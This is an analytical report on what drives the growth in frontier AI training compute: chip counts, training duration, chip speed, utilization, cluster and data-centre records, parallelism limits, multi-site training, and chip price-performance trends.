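Measured directly, training compute grows 4.17x a year, about 14% more than the product of the three medians. Over six years, this gap compounds to a factor of 2.2.

Missing data can easily produce a gap like this. Suppose an early run used 1,000 chips for 25 days. Two years later, company A uses 16,000 chips for 25 days and company B uses 4,000 chips for 100 days, so each uses 16 times as many chip-days as the early run. If both companies disclose both figures, the average growth (on a logarithmic scale) is 8x for chips and 2x for days, which multiply to the correct 16x. If A discloses only its days and B only its chips, the recorded growth is 4x for chips and none for days, which gives a product of 4x. If A instead discloses only its chips and B only its days, the product is 64x.

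When every model has a figure for every factor, the factors' fitted growth rates multiply to exactly the fitted growth rate of compute. This is because the fitted slope of a sum of logarithms equals the sum of the fitted slopes, provided that all the lines use the same models. Epoch AI's result is consistent with this. For models with all three factors on record, it found combined growth of 4.27x a year (10th to 90th percentile range: 3.58x to 4.93x), and the difference from the direct trend in compute was not statistically significant.

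So on the complete records, at least one of the three factors must have grown faster than its median in the table. The shares depend on which factor did, but Epoch AI did not publish the separate slopes for those models. If all the extra growth were in the number of chips, that factor would have grown 1.98x a year and would account for 47% of the growth. If it were all in training time, training time would account for 40% and the number of chips for only 36%, reversing their order.

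Some outside evidence suggests that the estimate for the number of chips is the low one. Epoch AI's medians for chip speed and chip count imply that the combined peak speed of the chips in a run grew 2.4x a year, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers clusters rather than models, found 3.0x a year for the leading company-owned clusters. But that study used each cluster's highest speed in any number format down to 8 bits, which would raise its growth rate even if the number of chips grew no faster.

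The match between 4.27x and 4.17x is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the two figures are not fully independent. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, when a developer does not report training compute, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's size and data. If it can't, it multiplies chip-time by peak speed and an assumed utilization. For ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model, it multiplied the reported 2,500 V100-days by a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 30% to get 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. For such models, the compute estimate is the product of the three factors times a constant, so the two trends would agree even if the assumed utilization were badly wrong.

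### Why utilization is missing from the breakdown

The physical identity has a fourth factor, utilization. Only 22 of the frontier models had a utilization estimate, and among those, utilization grew 1.1x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.0x to 1.2x. Epoch AI examined this factor but left it out because it considered the sample too small, the data too poor and the effect too slight.

Including utilization would change the other factors' shares only slightly. Its growth factor of 1.1 has a logarithm of 0.041, which raises the sum of the logarithms from 0.562 to 0.603. Utilization then accounts for 7% of the growth (90% interval 0% to 12%), the number of chips for 38%, training time for 31% and chip speed for 25%.

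The complete records don't support rising utilization as the explanation for the shortfall, even though 3.65 × 1.1 is 4.0, close to 4.17. In those records, the other three factors already multiply to 4.27x, which leaves no room for a rise in utilization, but the ranges are wide enough to allow one. The 22 estimates are probably too few to show whether developers have been getting steadily better at keeping their chips busy.

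### Other samples and start dates

Epoch AI repeated the analysis for models that were among the five or fifteen largest at release, instead of the ten largest. The growth rates and each factor's share stayed fairly stable, and none of the differences were statistically significant. The biggest change was in the top five, where the share attributed to the number of chips rose from 0.40 to 0.48.

That change could be chance, but it goes in the direction one would expect if companies reach the very top partly by building unusually large clusters. The resulting figure is also close to the 47% for GPT-4 to Grok 3, though this is hardly independent evidence, since both models are likely to be in Epoch AI's sample or its later versions. Still, for the very largest runs, "about half" may be a better guess than "about 40%".

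Changing the first year to 2017 or 2019 also made little difference, except that chip speed grew 1.6x a year from 2017, compared with 1.4x from 2018. If the other two factors kept their growth rates, the faster rate would raise chip speed's share from 27% to 33%, about level with training time.

Number formats probably explain part of this. When a model's format is undisclosed, Epoch AI counts some chips at their 32-bit speed if the model was published before late June 2017 and at their 16-bit speed if it was published later. Starting in 2017 includes more models from the 32-bit era, which lowers the start of the trend line and makes it steeper. Developers did gain speed by switching to shorter numbers, but this was a one-time gain and doesn't mean chips were improving faster.

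### More chips or more days

The combined growth of chip count and training time is more reliable than the split between them. Developers can finish sooner on a large cluster or run longer on a small one. Estimation errors can also affect the split. When an analyst knows a run's total chip-hours but has to guess the number of chips, guessing double the true number halves the estimated training time. These errors cancel when the two estimates are multiplied, but they remain in the separate trends.

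Multiplying the median growth rates for the number of chips and training time gives growth of 2.6x a year in chip-hours, which accounts for 73% of the total growth in training compute. The remaining 27% came from faster chips. Most errors in splitting chip-hours into chips and hours would not change these shares much.

Trends over time also don't show why the factors rose together. A regression might separate their effects if some developers had lengthened only their training runs and others had enlarged only their clusters. But Epoch AI did not try to estimate such effects, so its shares divide up the growth arithmetically and don't measure what caused it.

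### Missing records

The bootstrap intervals cover only part of the uncertainty. They reflect the scatter among models with records, so they capture random errors in those records fairly well, but they can't account for models without records.

Epoch AI's full database covers 3,731 models, far more than the 63 frontier models, and many entries have gaps. It includes training compute for 38% of models, the type of chip for 32%, the number of chips for 23%, training time for 15% and the preferred measure of utilization for 2%. Coverage of frontier models may be better, but Epoch AI's write-up of the breakdown doesn't say how many models each of the three main trends is based on.

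The gaps can bias the estimates as well as make them noisier, because companies choose what to disclose and their habits have changed. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Meta, which documented Llama 3.1 in detail, released no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

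If the developers of the largest recent runs stop publishing chip counts and training times, the recent end of each trend depends more on smaller runs, which could easily bias the slope downwards. The trend in total compute is less affected, because Epoch AI can sometimes estimate a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is public. These estimates add points to the compute trend but provide no information about chips or training time. The three factors would then multiply to less than the growth in compute, as they do in the data.

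A company may also use only part of its announced cluster for one run, which creates a bias in the other direction. An analyst who records the full cluster size will overstate the growth in chips and, if the compute estimate is right, understate the growth in training time or utilization. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

Errors in individual records can be very large. Epoch AI labels each model's figures for compute, parameters and data as "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning that it expects 90% of them to be accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or 31. GPT-4's figures are labeled "speculative". Across dozens of models, such errors mostly average out if they are independent, but not if they come from a shared assumption. For example, if analysts assumed that every frontier run of undisclosed length lasted about three months, they would flatten the trend in training time and make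 its uncertainty interval misleadingly narrow.

### One average for several changing years

A single growth rate for the whole period since 2018 can hide changes within it. For instance, language models caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds only around 2020, so the systems in the early part of the sample are rather different from those in the later part.

Epoch AI later estimated that training time had grown about 1.4x a year for the top five language models since 2020, slower than the 1.53x in the breakdown. It still attributed about a third of the growth in compute to longer runs. But compute for that group grew 5x a year, and the logarithm of 1.4 is 21% of the logarithm of 5, so longer runs probably account for closer to a fifth of the growth. The two estimates cover different models, so this does not prove that the contribution of longer runs has shrunk.

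The most capable models are also no longer necessarily those trained with the most compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Over the same period, the training compute of the largest models kept growing about 5x a year. Developers of the most capable models had found that extra post-training improved performance more cheaply than a bigger pre-training run. A breakdown based on the ten largest models therefore may not apply to the most capable ones.

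Epoch AI does not appear to have re-estimated the breakdown using models from 2025 and 2026. None of the studies from April to November 2026 listed on its *AI scaling* research page repeats the analysis. Its dashboard, updated in November 2026, still attributes compute growth to more chips, longer training and better processors, but gives no new estimates of each factor's share.

Refitting the trends with new models would be harder than the original fit. Epoch AI's filters would remove any new model built on an earlier base, which may include Grok 4, and two of the three trends would also exclude models trained on a mixture of chips. Epoch AI also defines training time as the time elapsed across all stages, including reinforcement learning. That works well when one cluster runs every stage, but Microsoft used 8,192 chips to pre-train MAI-Base-1 and 4,864 in its largest reinforcement-learning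 job, so multiplying the total time by either count would give the wrong number of chip-hours.

The choice of models would also matter more. Anthropic said in late 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often considerably less. backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this figure includes post-training. These models therefore used at most a fifth of the compute estimated for Grok 4, a model from the year before. Adding them would flatten the recent trend in compute, but a strict top-ten rule might exclude many of them.

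## Counts of chips in training runs, clusters and data centres

Developers that say little about their models often still announce their clusters, and satellites can photograph the data centres. Counts of chips in clusters and data centres therefore give evidence on the growth in chips that depends much less on disclosures about training runs. However, they measure the chips a company could have used, which may be far more than it used in any one run.

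### The largest AI supercomputers since 2019

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* uses company announcements, supercomputer rankings and automated web searches to compile data on about 500 systems that opened between 2019 and early 2025. To be included, a system needed AI chips on a single campus and at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. The paper fits trend lines to the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten by 16-bit peak performance when they opened.

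The peak performance of these leading systems grew 2.5x a year (90% interval 2.4x to 2.7x), doubling every nine months. Half of that growth came from the number of chips, which grew 1.6x a year (1.5x to 1.8x), and half from the speed of each chip, which also grew 1.6x a year (1.5x to 1.7x).

The systems that held the record show how uneven this growth was.

| Date | Leading system | Chips | 16-bit peak FLOP/s |
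|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit (US government) | 27,648 | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight (China) | 108,000 | 6.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| June 2022 | Frontier (US government) | 38,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| June 2024 | Meta GenAI 2024a | 24,576 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| March 2025 | Colossus (xAI) | 200,000 | 2.0 × 10²⁰ |

Between Summit and Meta's cluster, the record rose sevenfold although the number of chips fell slightly. It then rose eightfold in nine months. xAI's chips had the same peak speed as Meta's, so the whole increase came from using more of them.

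From Summit in January 2019 to Colossus in March 2025, performance grew 1.9x a year and the number of chips 1.4x, well below the fitted rates. Summit was unusually large for its time. Several systems from 2017 and 2018 were also well above the later trend, and the researchers warn that including earlier systems would probably lower the growth rate for the number of chips. Those machines mostly did scientific work, so they are weak evidence of the hardware available for training AI models.

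The study covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, and its coverage varies by company. It includes 43% of Meta's chips, less than 4% of Google's TPUs and none of Apple's chips. Such gaps don't bias a growth rate if they stay the same over time, but a few missing Google clusters could change the top ten in any year. The clusters' opening dates are also approximate, since the researchers often had to use the date of the first public report.

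The number of chips in even a well-publicised cluster can be hard to establish. xAI's *Our gigafactory* gives both 200,000 and 180,000 on the same page as the number of H100s in its "single interconnected cluster". *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the total at 200,000 chips but says that about 50,000 were probably H200s.

### From clusters to training runs

For frontier models, the number of chips grew 1.69x a year and their speed grew 1.41x, which multiply to 2.4x. That is close to the 2.5x for leading supercomputers, but more chips account for 60% of the combined growth for frontier models and 50% for supercomputers.

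Government machines explain the difference. Among company-owned systems, the number of chips grew 1.82x a year and the speed of each chip 1.50x, so the number of chips again accounts for 60% of the growth. This is the better comparison because companies train nearly all frontier models. The match is partly luck because the intervals are wide, and the two datasets overlap because some clusters came from Epoch AI's model database. Still, the match makes it less likely that gaps in the model records have badly distorted the split.

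A cluster's peak performance leads to a run's compute in three further steps:

**training compute = peak FLOP/s of the cluster × share of the cluster used × utilization × seconds**

Frontier training compute grew 4.17x a year in Epoch AI's breakdown. Dividing that by the growth in cluster performance gives the combined growth in training time, the share of the cluster used, and utilization. Training time grew 1.53x a year, and dividing by that too leaves the combined growth in cluster share and utilization.

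| Clusters and number format | Growth in performance | Left for share, utilization and time | Left for share and utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leading systems, 16-bit | 2.54x | 1.64x | 1.07x |
| Company-owned, 16-bit | 2.69x | 1.55x | 1.01x |
| Company-owned, fastest format from 8 to 32 bits | 3.00x | 1.39x | 0.91x |

Larger and faster clusters explain part of the growth in training compute, and longer runs explain most or all of the rest. The last column is close to 1x in every row, so there is no sign that developers have been using a rapidly growing share of their clusters or running them much more efficiently. This method can't detect slow changes, because a 10% error in any of the growth rates would move the last column by about as much as its distance from 1x.

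*Trends in AI Supercomputers* includes a more direct test. For each of the largest training runs, the researchers divided total compute by the run's length and by an assumed utilization of 40% to estimate the peak performance it needed. They estimated the length from a trend line if the developer had not reported it. The performance needed grew 3.4x a year, while the performance of the largest company clusters grew 3.0x a year. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

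By this method, the largest clusters had about ten times the performance that the largest runs needed. The gap was smaller for the best-known runs. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, two-thirds of the chips in a cluster like GenAI 2024a, where the run presumably took place. xAI trained Grok 3 on 100,000 chips, which was all that Colossus had in September 2024 but only half of what it had when the model came out. In both cases, the cluster had three to four times the performance that the run needed, but a factor of two in that gap arises only because the study counts H100s at their 8-bit speed. Estimating a run's chip count from the size of its developer's cluster therefore requires knowing when training took place, and the estimate may still be off by a factor of several.

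### The single-site record since 2024

The supercomputer study ends in March 2025. The best evidence for the period since then is Epoch AI's database of large data centres. Epoch finds the sites through news reports, permits and satellite images, and estimates how much AI computing capacity each one has. The capacity of the largest site has grown about fifteenfold since September 2024.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
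|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 1,100,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,500,000 |

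In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted a trend line to the records up to May and found growth of 3.3x a year, or a doubling every seven months. Colossus 2 has since kept the record growing at close to that rate, with growth of about 3.4x a year from September 2024 to November 2026. The fitted rate is based on only ten data points, all of them estimates. When Epoch AI randomly varied the capacities and opening dates within their likely errors, 90% of the fitted rates were between 2.3x and 5.1x a year.

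This is faster than the 2.5x a year for leading supercomputers, mostly because the two trends cover different systems and measure performance differently. Epoch AI measures sites by their peak 8-bit performance, and companies own all the record-holders. For company-owned supercomputers measured in 8-bit performance, the earlier study found growth of 3.2x a year since mid-2021. The two rates are practically the same, so the data-centre boom since 2024 has continued the earlier trend in the largest sites without clearly accelerating it.

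Epoch AI's coverage is also much better than the earlier study's. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented a database of 13 American sites with about 15% of world capacity. By 3 December 2026, the share had reached 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. This increase in coverage would make total recorded capacity grow faster than actual capacity. The record for the largest single site is less vulnerable to this problem, because it depends only on finding the largest site at each date, and Epoch AI searched for the largest ones first.

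### Why H100-equivalents grow faster than chip counts

Epoch AI calculates a site's H100-equivalents by dividing the total 8-bit peak performance of its chips by that of one H100, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. A chip faster than an H100 therefore counts as more than one H100.

Colossus 2 is a good example because a SpaceX securities filing gives actual chip counts. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the site had about 440,000 NVIDIA GB200 and GB300 chips by mid-2026. Each counts as roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents, for a total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips in February 2025, each counting as one H100-equivalent. Between the two, capacity rose 5.6-fold but the number of chips rose only 2.2-fold, so more chips account for 46% of the growth and faster chips for 54%. Starting instead from the 100,000 chips of September 2024 raises the share for more chips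 to 62%, because it adds another doubling of the chip count while the change in chip generation stays the same.

A site can also have more chips than H100-equivalents. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 112,000 of the company's Ascend chips, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

For most sites, the number of chips is an estimate. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment or permits, infers which chips it probably contains from the owner's recent purchases, and divides the power by what each chip needs. If it assumes a newer chip than the site has, it will overstate the site's computing capacity and attribute too much of the growth to faster chips. A trend in these chip counts would largely reflect Epoch AI's assumptions about which chips each owner bought.

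H100-equivalents also measure peak performance, not useful work. A site with 2.5 times as many H100-equivalents may train a given model at much less than 2.5 times the speed, as Microsoft's small gain from GB200s in training MAI-Base-1 suggests.

### Why a site's capacity is only an upper limit

At 30% of its 8-bit peak, a site with 1.5 million H100-equivalents could do about 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. That is fifteen times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run, so the site could repeat that run in about a week. The capacity of the largest site grew fifteenfold after September 2024, but the largest known run grew by only about a quarter, from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Even allowing for undisclosed runs, the capacity of the largest site is clearly a poor guide to the size of the largest run.

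One reason is that companies share sites. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, and Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, although SpaceXAI owns both. The share of a site that each customer rents is often secret. Companies also need chips to serve their users and run experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A site can run many workloads at once, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

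The buildings at a single site may not work as one machine. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometres, and share an operator or hardware owner, whether or not a fast network connects them. The supercomputer study also included clusters without checking whether their networks could support a large training run. Its researchers argue that this matters little, because an owner can upgrade the network for roughly 10% to 20% of the cluster's total cost.

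### Dividing one training run among many chips

A large cluster is useful for a single training run only if the developer can divide the work among its chips. In each step of training, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's errors (the gradient), and use the result to adjust all the parameters. Each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so the steps have to happen one after another, and extra chips can speed up only the work within each step.

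Developers divide that work in four main ways, and usually combine several.

| Method | How it divides the work | What the chips must exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes part of the batch | Gradients for all the parameters, once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | Several chips share the calculations within each layer of the model | Partial results, several times per layer |
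| Pipeline parallelism | Different chips hold different layers | The output of each layer group, passed to the next |
| Expert parallelism | Different chips hold different expert blocks of a sparse model | Each token's data, sent to the experts that process it and back |

Tensor parallelism needs the fastest connections, so developers usually keep it within a server or rack. Pipeline parallelism sends less data, but some chips sit idle at the start and end of each batch while the pipeline fills and empties. Expert parallelism suits sparse models, where each token uses only a few of the expert blocks, but its traffic is hard to balance because some experts may receive more tokens than others.

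Data parallelism requires chips to communicate least often, so it is the natural way to divide training between large groups of chips. In one test, Google Cloud gave each pod of 256 TPUs its own copy of a model, split that copy among the pod's chips, and used data parallelism between pods. The cluster size is then the number of copies times the number of chips per copy. For example, 128 copies on 128 chips each would use 16,384 chips.

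### What limits the number of useful chips

Training more copies of the model in parallel requires either larger batches or less work per copy. Larger batches help at first, because averaging over more data gives a more accurate gradient. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, the gradient is already accurate enough that adding data to each step helps little, so doubling the batch nearly doubles the arithmetic per step without much reducing the number of steps.

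If the developer adds chips but keeps the batch size fixed, each step gets shorter and communication takes up a larger share of it. For example, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million tokens. If every batch had been the maximum size, the run would have taken about 235,000 steps, or about 20 seconds per step over 54 days on 2,048 chips.

Suppose that half a second of each step goes into communication that the chips can't do while calculating, and that this time stays constant as the cluster grows. Ten times as many chips would cut the calculation from 19.5 seconds to just under 2, and the whole step to 2.45 seconds, so training would go 8.2 times as fast. A hundred times as many chips, about as many as Colossus had in 2025, would make training only 29 times as fast, and utilization would fall to less than a third of its original level. Utilization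 therefore depends partly on the number of chips, and past a certain point it falls as a developer adds more.

Larger models make each training step more demanding. Work by Bergsma and colleagues, which Epoch AI uses for its projections, suggests that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. If a developer doubles both the parameters and the data, compute rises fourfold but the critical batch size rises only 1.4-fold, so the run needs 1.4 times as many steps. To finish in the same number of days, the developer must complete each step in about 70% of the previous time, even though it contains 2.8 times as much arithmetic. A longer run allows more time for each step. Faster chips speed up the arithmetic, but they don't shorten the time a signal takes to cross the network.

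Breakdowns also become more frequent. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days with up to 16,384 chips, about one every 2.8 hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 200,000 chips would stop about every 14 minutes. Developers can reduce the disruption with spare chips and quick restarts. Lockwood's *LLM training at scale* also describes asynchronous training, a new technique in which copies of the model don't have to stay continuously in step, so the others can continue when one fails.

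None of these limits seems to have stopped the growth in chips. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a hypothetical 100-day run on about 3.7 million GPUs, nearly twenty times as many as Colossus had in March 2025. With 2,000 trillion tokens of data and a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, the model would need 1.8 million steps, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each. That is a quarter of the time DeepSeek had per step, but Epoch AI calculates that it is long enough to be workable. The calculation assumes, however, that engineers can already coordinate the chips within each site, and no developer is known to have trained a model on anything close to 3.7 million GPUs.

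### One run across several sites

A single site's capacity limits a training run only if the developer keeps the run at that site. Google stopped doing so with Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023. Thomas Kurian, who heads Google Cloud, said in DCD's *Training Gemini* that the company had trained it "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), describes the arrangement. Each SuperPod, a large group of TPUs, held a copy of the model divided among its chips. Google used data parallelism across the SuperPods, some of which were in different data centres, and still synchronised all the copies at every step.

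According to Epoch AI, Google later split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and NVIDIA tested a similar method in 2025 on a model with 340 billion parameters, using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4.5 at several sites too.

At every training step, the links between sites must carry one gradient per parameter. Epoch AI's hypothetical run trains a model with 72 trillion parameters across 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometre fibre network. To keep the slowdown below 5%, the sites must finish each exchange within a quarter of a second. At 16 bits each, the gradients total about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits. A link that carries 6 × 10¹⁵ bits a second can send them in 0.19 seconds, and the signal takes another 0.024 seconds to travel through the fibre. The total is about 0.22 seconds, just within the limit.

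Capacity is the major problem in this example, and distance is a minor one. Each link would carry 30 times as much as MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost only $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Ordinary home internet connections are far too slow, typically uploading about 60 million bits a second, a hundred-millionth of what the example needs. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* concludes that volunteers and small developers could technically train a frontier-sized model over the internet, but are unlikely to gather enough chips to do so this decade.

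Companies have reasons to prefer a single site, since long links between sites add points of failure and permits for fibre across several states take time. Epoch AI expects developers to build the largest sites they can get power for and to spread a training run across sites only when they need more power. Reinforcement learning may lead them to spread runs out sooner, because the chips that generate a model's attempts at problems don't have to exchange gradients at every step and can more easily be placed far from the chips that update the model.

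As developers train more across multiple sites, the number of chips at any one site becomes a poorer guide to the size of the largest run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* leaves out systems spread over several campuses, and Epoch AI's data-centre record covers one site at a time. If multi-site runs have become common since Gemini Ultra, both sources could miss part of the growth in chips per run, even if they listed every site.

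## Chip performance, prices and the delay before new chips are used

The chips in frontier training runs have become faster as well as more numerous. Their speed has grown 1.41x a year since 2018. Published growth rates for AI chips range from 1.28x to 1.6x a year, mostly because they measure different things. Some are for speed per chip, which belongs in the physical identity, and others are for speed per dollar, which belongs in the financial identity. Some weight every chip model equally, and others include only the chips that companies bought or used.

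| Measure | Chips covered | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip, 32-bit | All AI chips | 1.28x |
| Speed per chip, 16-bit | All AI chips | 1.38x |
| Speed per chip, 16-bit | Chips in leading clusters, 2019–2025 | 1.6x |
| Price-performance, including the server | Leading data-centre GPUs | 1.3x |
| Price-performance, 32-bit | 33 AI chips, 2010–2023 | 1.39x |
| Performance per dollar spent | 24 AI chips weighted by sales, 2023–2025 | 1.49x |

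The three rates for speed come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which suggests that leading clusters improved faster because they contain leading chips rather than average ones. That can only be part of the reason, because if buyers always chose the best chips, their chips would stay ahead by a constant margin, improving at the same rate as everyone else's. The margin must have widened, partly because some early clusters used slow chips. Sunway OceanLight, the record-holder in 2021, had chips that Epoch AI lists at 5.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 16-bit, less than half the speed of NVIDIA's older V100.

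Speed per dollar has grown more slowly than speed per chip, because newer chips cost more. For the same chips and number formats,

**growth in speed = growth in price per chip × growth in price-performance**

NVIDIA's GB300, which began shipping in mid-2025, is roughly 200 times as fast as the company's P100 from 2016. It costs about 5.5 times as much in 2025 dollars, so Epoch AI calculates that it delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over the nine years and four months between the two releases, speed grew by an average of 1.76x a year, price by 1.20x and performance per dollar by 1.47x. Using 1.76x as the growth in FLOP per dollar would ignore the increase in price.

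Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that price-performance across chip models doubled every 2.1 years, or grew 1.39x a year. It used inflation-adjusted release prices where it could. For chips that companies only rent out, it estimated prices from cloud rental prices, assuming a 40% profit margin. Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (2024) reported a slower rate for leading data-centre GPUs. For that comparison, Epoch AI divided the price of an eight-GPU server by eight, so the price per GPU includes a share of the cost of the server and the links between its chips.

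The gap between 1.3x and 1.39x may not reflect a real difference, because the 2023 study's range for the doubling time, 1.6 to 2.9 years, corresponds to growth of 1.27x to 1.54x a year. That range includes the sales-weighted rate of 1.49x. The study's trend is also for 32-bit arithmetic, in which the best-value chip was a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX. Gaming cards can offer more operations per dollar than data-centre chips, but they lack the fast connections that large training runs need.

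### What buyers got for their money

A trend across chip models gives a chip that sold in the millions no more weight than one that hardly sold at all. In its 2026 study, Epoch AI instead weighted chips by sales. It covered 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. For each quarter it calculated

**performance per dollar = sum of (speed × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)**

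where both sums run over all the chip models. Speed here means bit-operations per second, which is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. This puts chips with different number formats on one scale. Prices are in 2025 dollars and cover the chip alone, without its server.

The averages in this table are calculated from the study's figures for each chip and are relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. Blackwell is the NVIDIA generation that includes the GB200 and GB300.

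| Quarter | Spending (billion 2025 dollars) | Blackwell's share of spending | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2024 Q2 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| 2024 Q4 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q2 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025 Q3 | 50.9 | 72% | 2.27 |
| 2025 Q4 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

In the last quarter, for example, buyers spent $60.1 billion and got as much peak performance as $140 billion would have bought in H100s, an average of 2.3 times as much per dollar.

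Performance per dollar rose 49% a year on a trend line through the 12 quarters (90% interval 36% to 66%), which is a doubling every 1.7 years. But it grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then about doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell.

The H100 is 3.2 times as fast as the A100, which it replaced, but buyers paid about two and a half times as much for it in 2023, when H100s were reportedly scarce. At those prices, it offered only about 27% more performance per dollar, which helps explain the long flat period. In late 2024, the GB200 offered about 90% more performance per dollar than the H100, because it was 2.5 times as fast and cost only about 1.3 times as much.

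Export controls also affected when average performance per dollar rose. The H20, a slowed-down chip that NVIDIA made for China, offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar and accounted for 10% of spending in the last quarter of 2024. Excluding it raises that quarter's average by 9%. Sales collapsed after the United States restricted the chip in April 2025, so part of the later rise in the average came from the H20 leaving the market.

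The 49% rate is an uncertain guide to later years because the 12 quarters include only one full change of generation after the H100 took over. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the last, or 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because nearly all the growth came in one burst between two flatter periods. The burst was over by the end of 2025, when the average rose only about 2% in the final quarter. In November 2026 Epoch AI still gave 1.49x as the current rate, based on the same period.

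### Prices that don't mean the same thing

NVIDIA sells its chips to other companies, so the study uses the price those customers pay. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so for these chips the study uses what the two companies pay the firms that help produce them, which is much closer to the manufacturing cost.

This makes Google's and Amazon's chips look very cheap. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $4,100 for a TPU v6e, while a GB200 sells for $33,000 to $42,000. At these prices, the TPU offers 3.3 times as much peak performance per dollar. But a TPU v6e costs $1,600 to $1,900 to make, while NVIDIA's B200, the chip the GB200 is based on, costs about $6,400. Per dollar of manufacturing cost, the TPU's advantage is only about 1.5 times. More than half of the apparent advantage (on a logarithmic scale) therefore comes from NVIDIA's higher profit margin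 rather than from better engineering.

The gap between Google's and NVIDIA's chips is also smaller when the comparison includes costs beyond the price of the chip. SemiAnalysis made such a comparison and found that Google's next chip, the TPU v7, offered up to 50% better performance per dollar than NVIDIA's B200 and B300 when running finished models. Epoch AI's chip prices and peak speeds alone would make the TPU v7 nearly three times as cost-effective as NVIDIA's GB200.

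These low prices have not distorted the growth rate much so far. The TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 together accounted for only 5% of spending in the last quarter of 2025, and leaving them out lowers that quarter's average from 2.32 to 2.18. The distortion could grow as TPU sales rise. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, Google's main production partner, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. Google and Broadcom have also begun selling TPUs to outside customers. If those customers pay more than Google does, measured performance per dollar will fall even though the chip is the same.

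NVIDIA's prices are uncertain too. SemiAnalysis estimated that by 2025 large cloud companies were paying about $190,000 for a whole eight-chip H100 server, or less than $24,000 per chip. It put a rack of 72 GB200s at $3.2 million or more, which is at least $44,000 per chip. At these prices, the GB200 offers about 1.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, compared with 1.76 times in the sales-weighted study. The rack includes more networking than the server, so this comparison somewhat understates the GB200's advantage. But the H100's price had also fallen a lot, and such discounts can make an old chip nearly as good a buy as a new one.

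### Matrix units and shorter numbers

The 200-fold gain from P100 to GB300 depends heavily on the kind of arithmetic. The 32-bit and 16-bit speeds below come from Epoch AI, and every comparison uses a price ratio of 5.5.

| Arithmetic | P100 | GB300 | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit, FLOP/s | 9.3 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹³ | 8.6x | 1.6x |
| Fastest 16-bit, FLOP/s | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 130x | 24x |
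| Bit-operations per second | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 200x | 37x |

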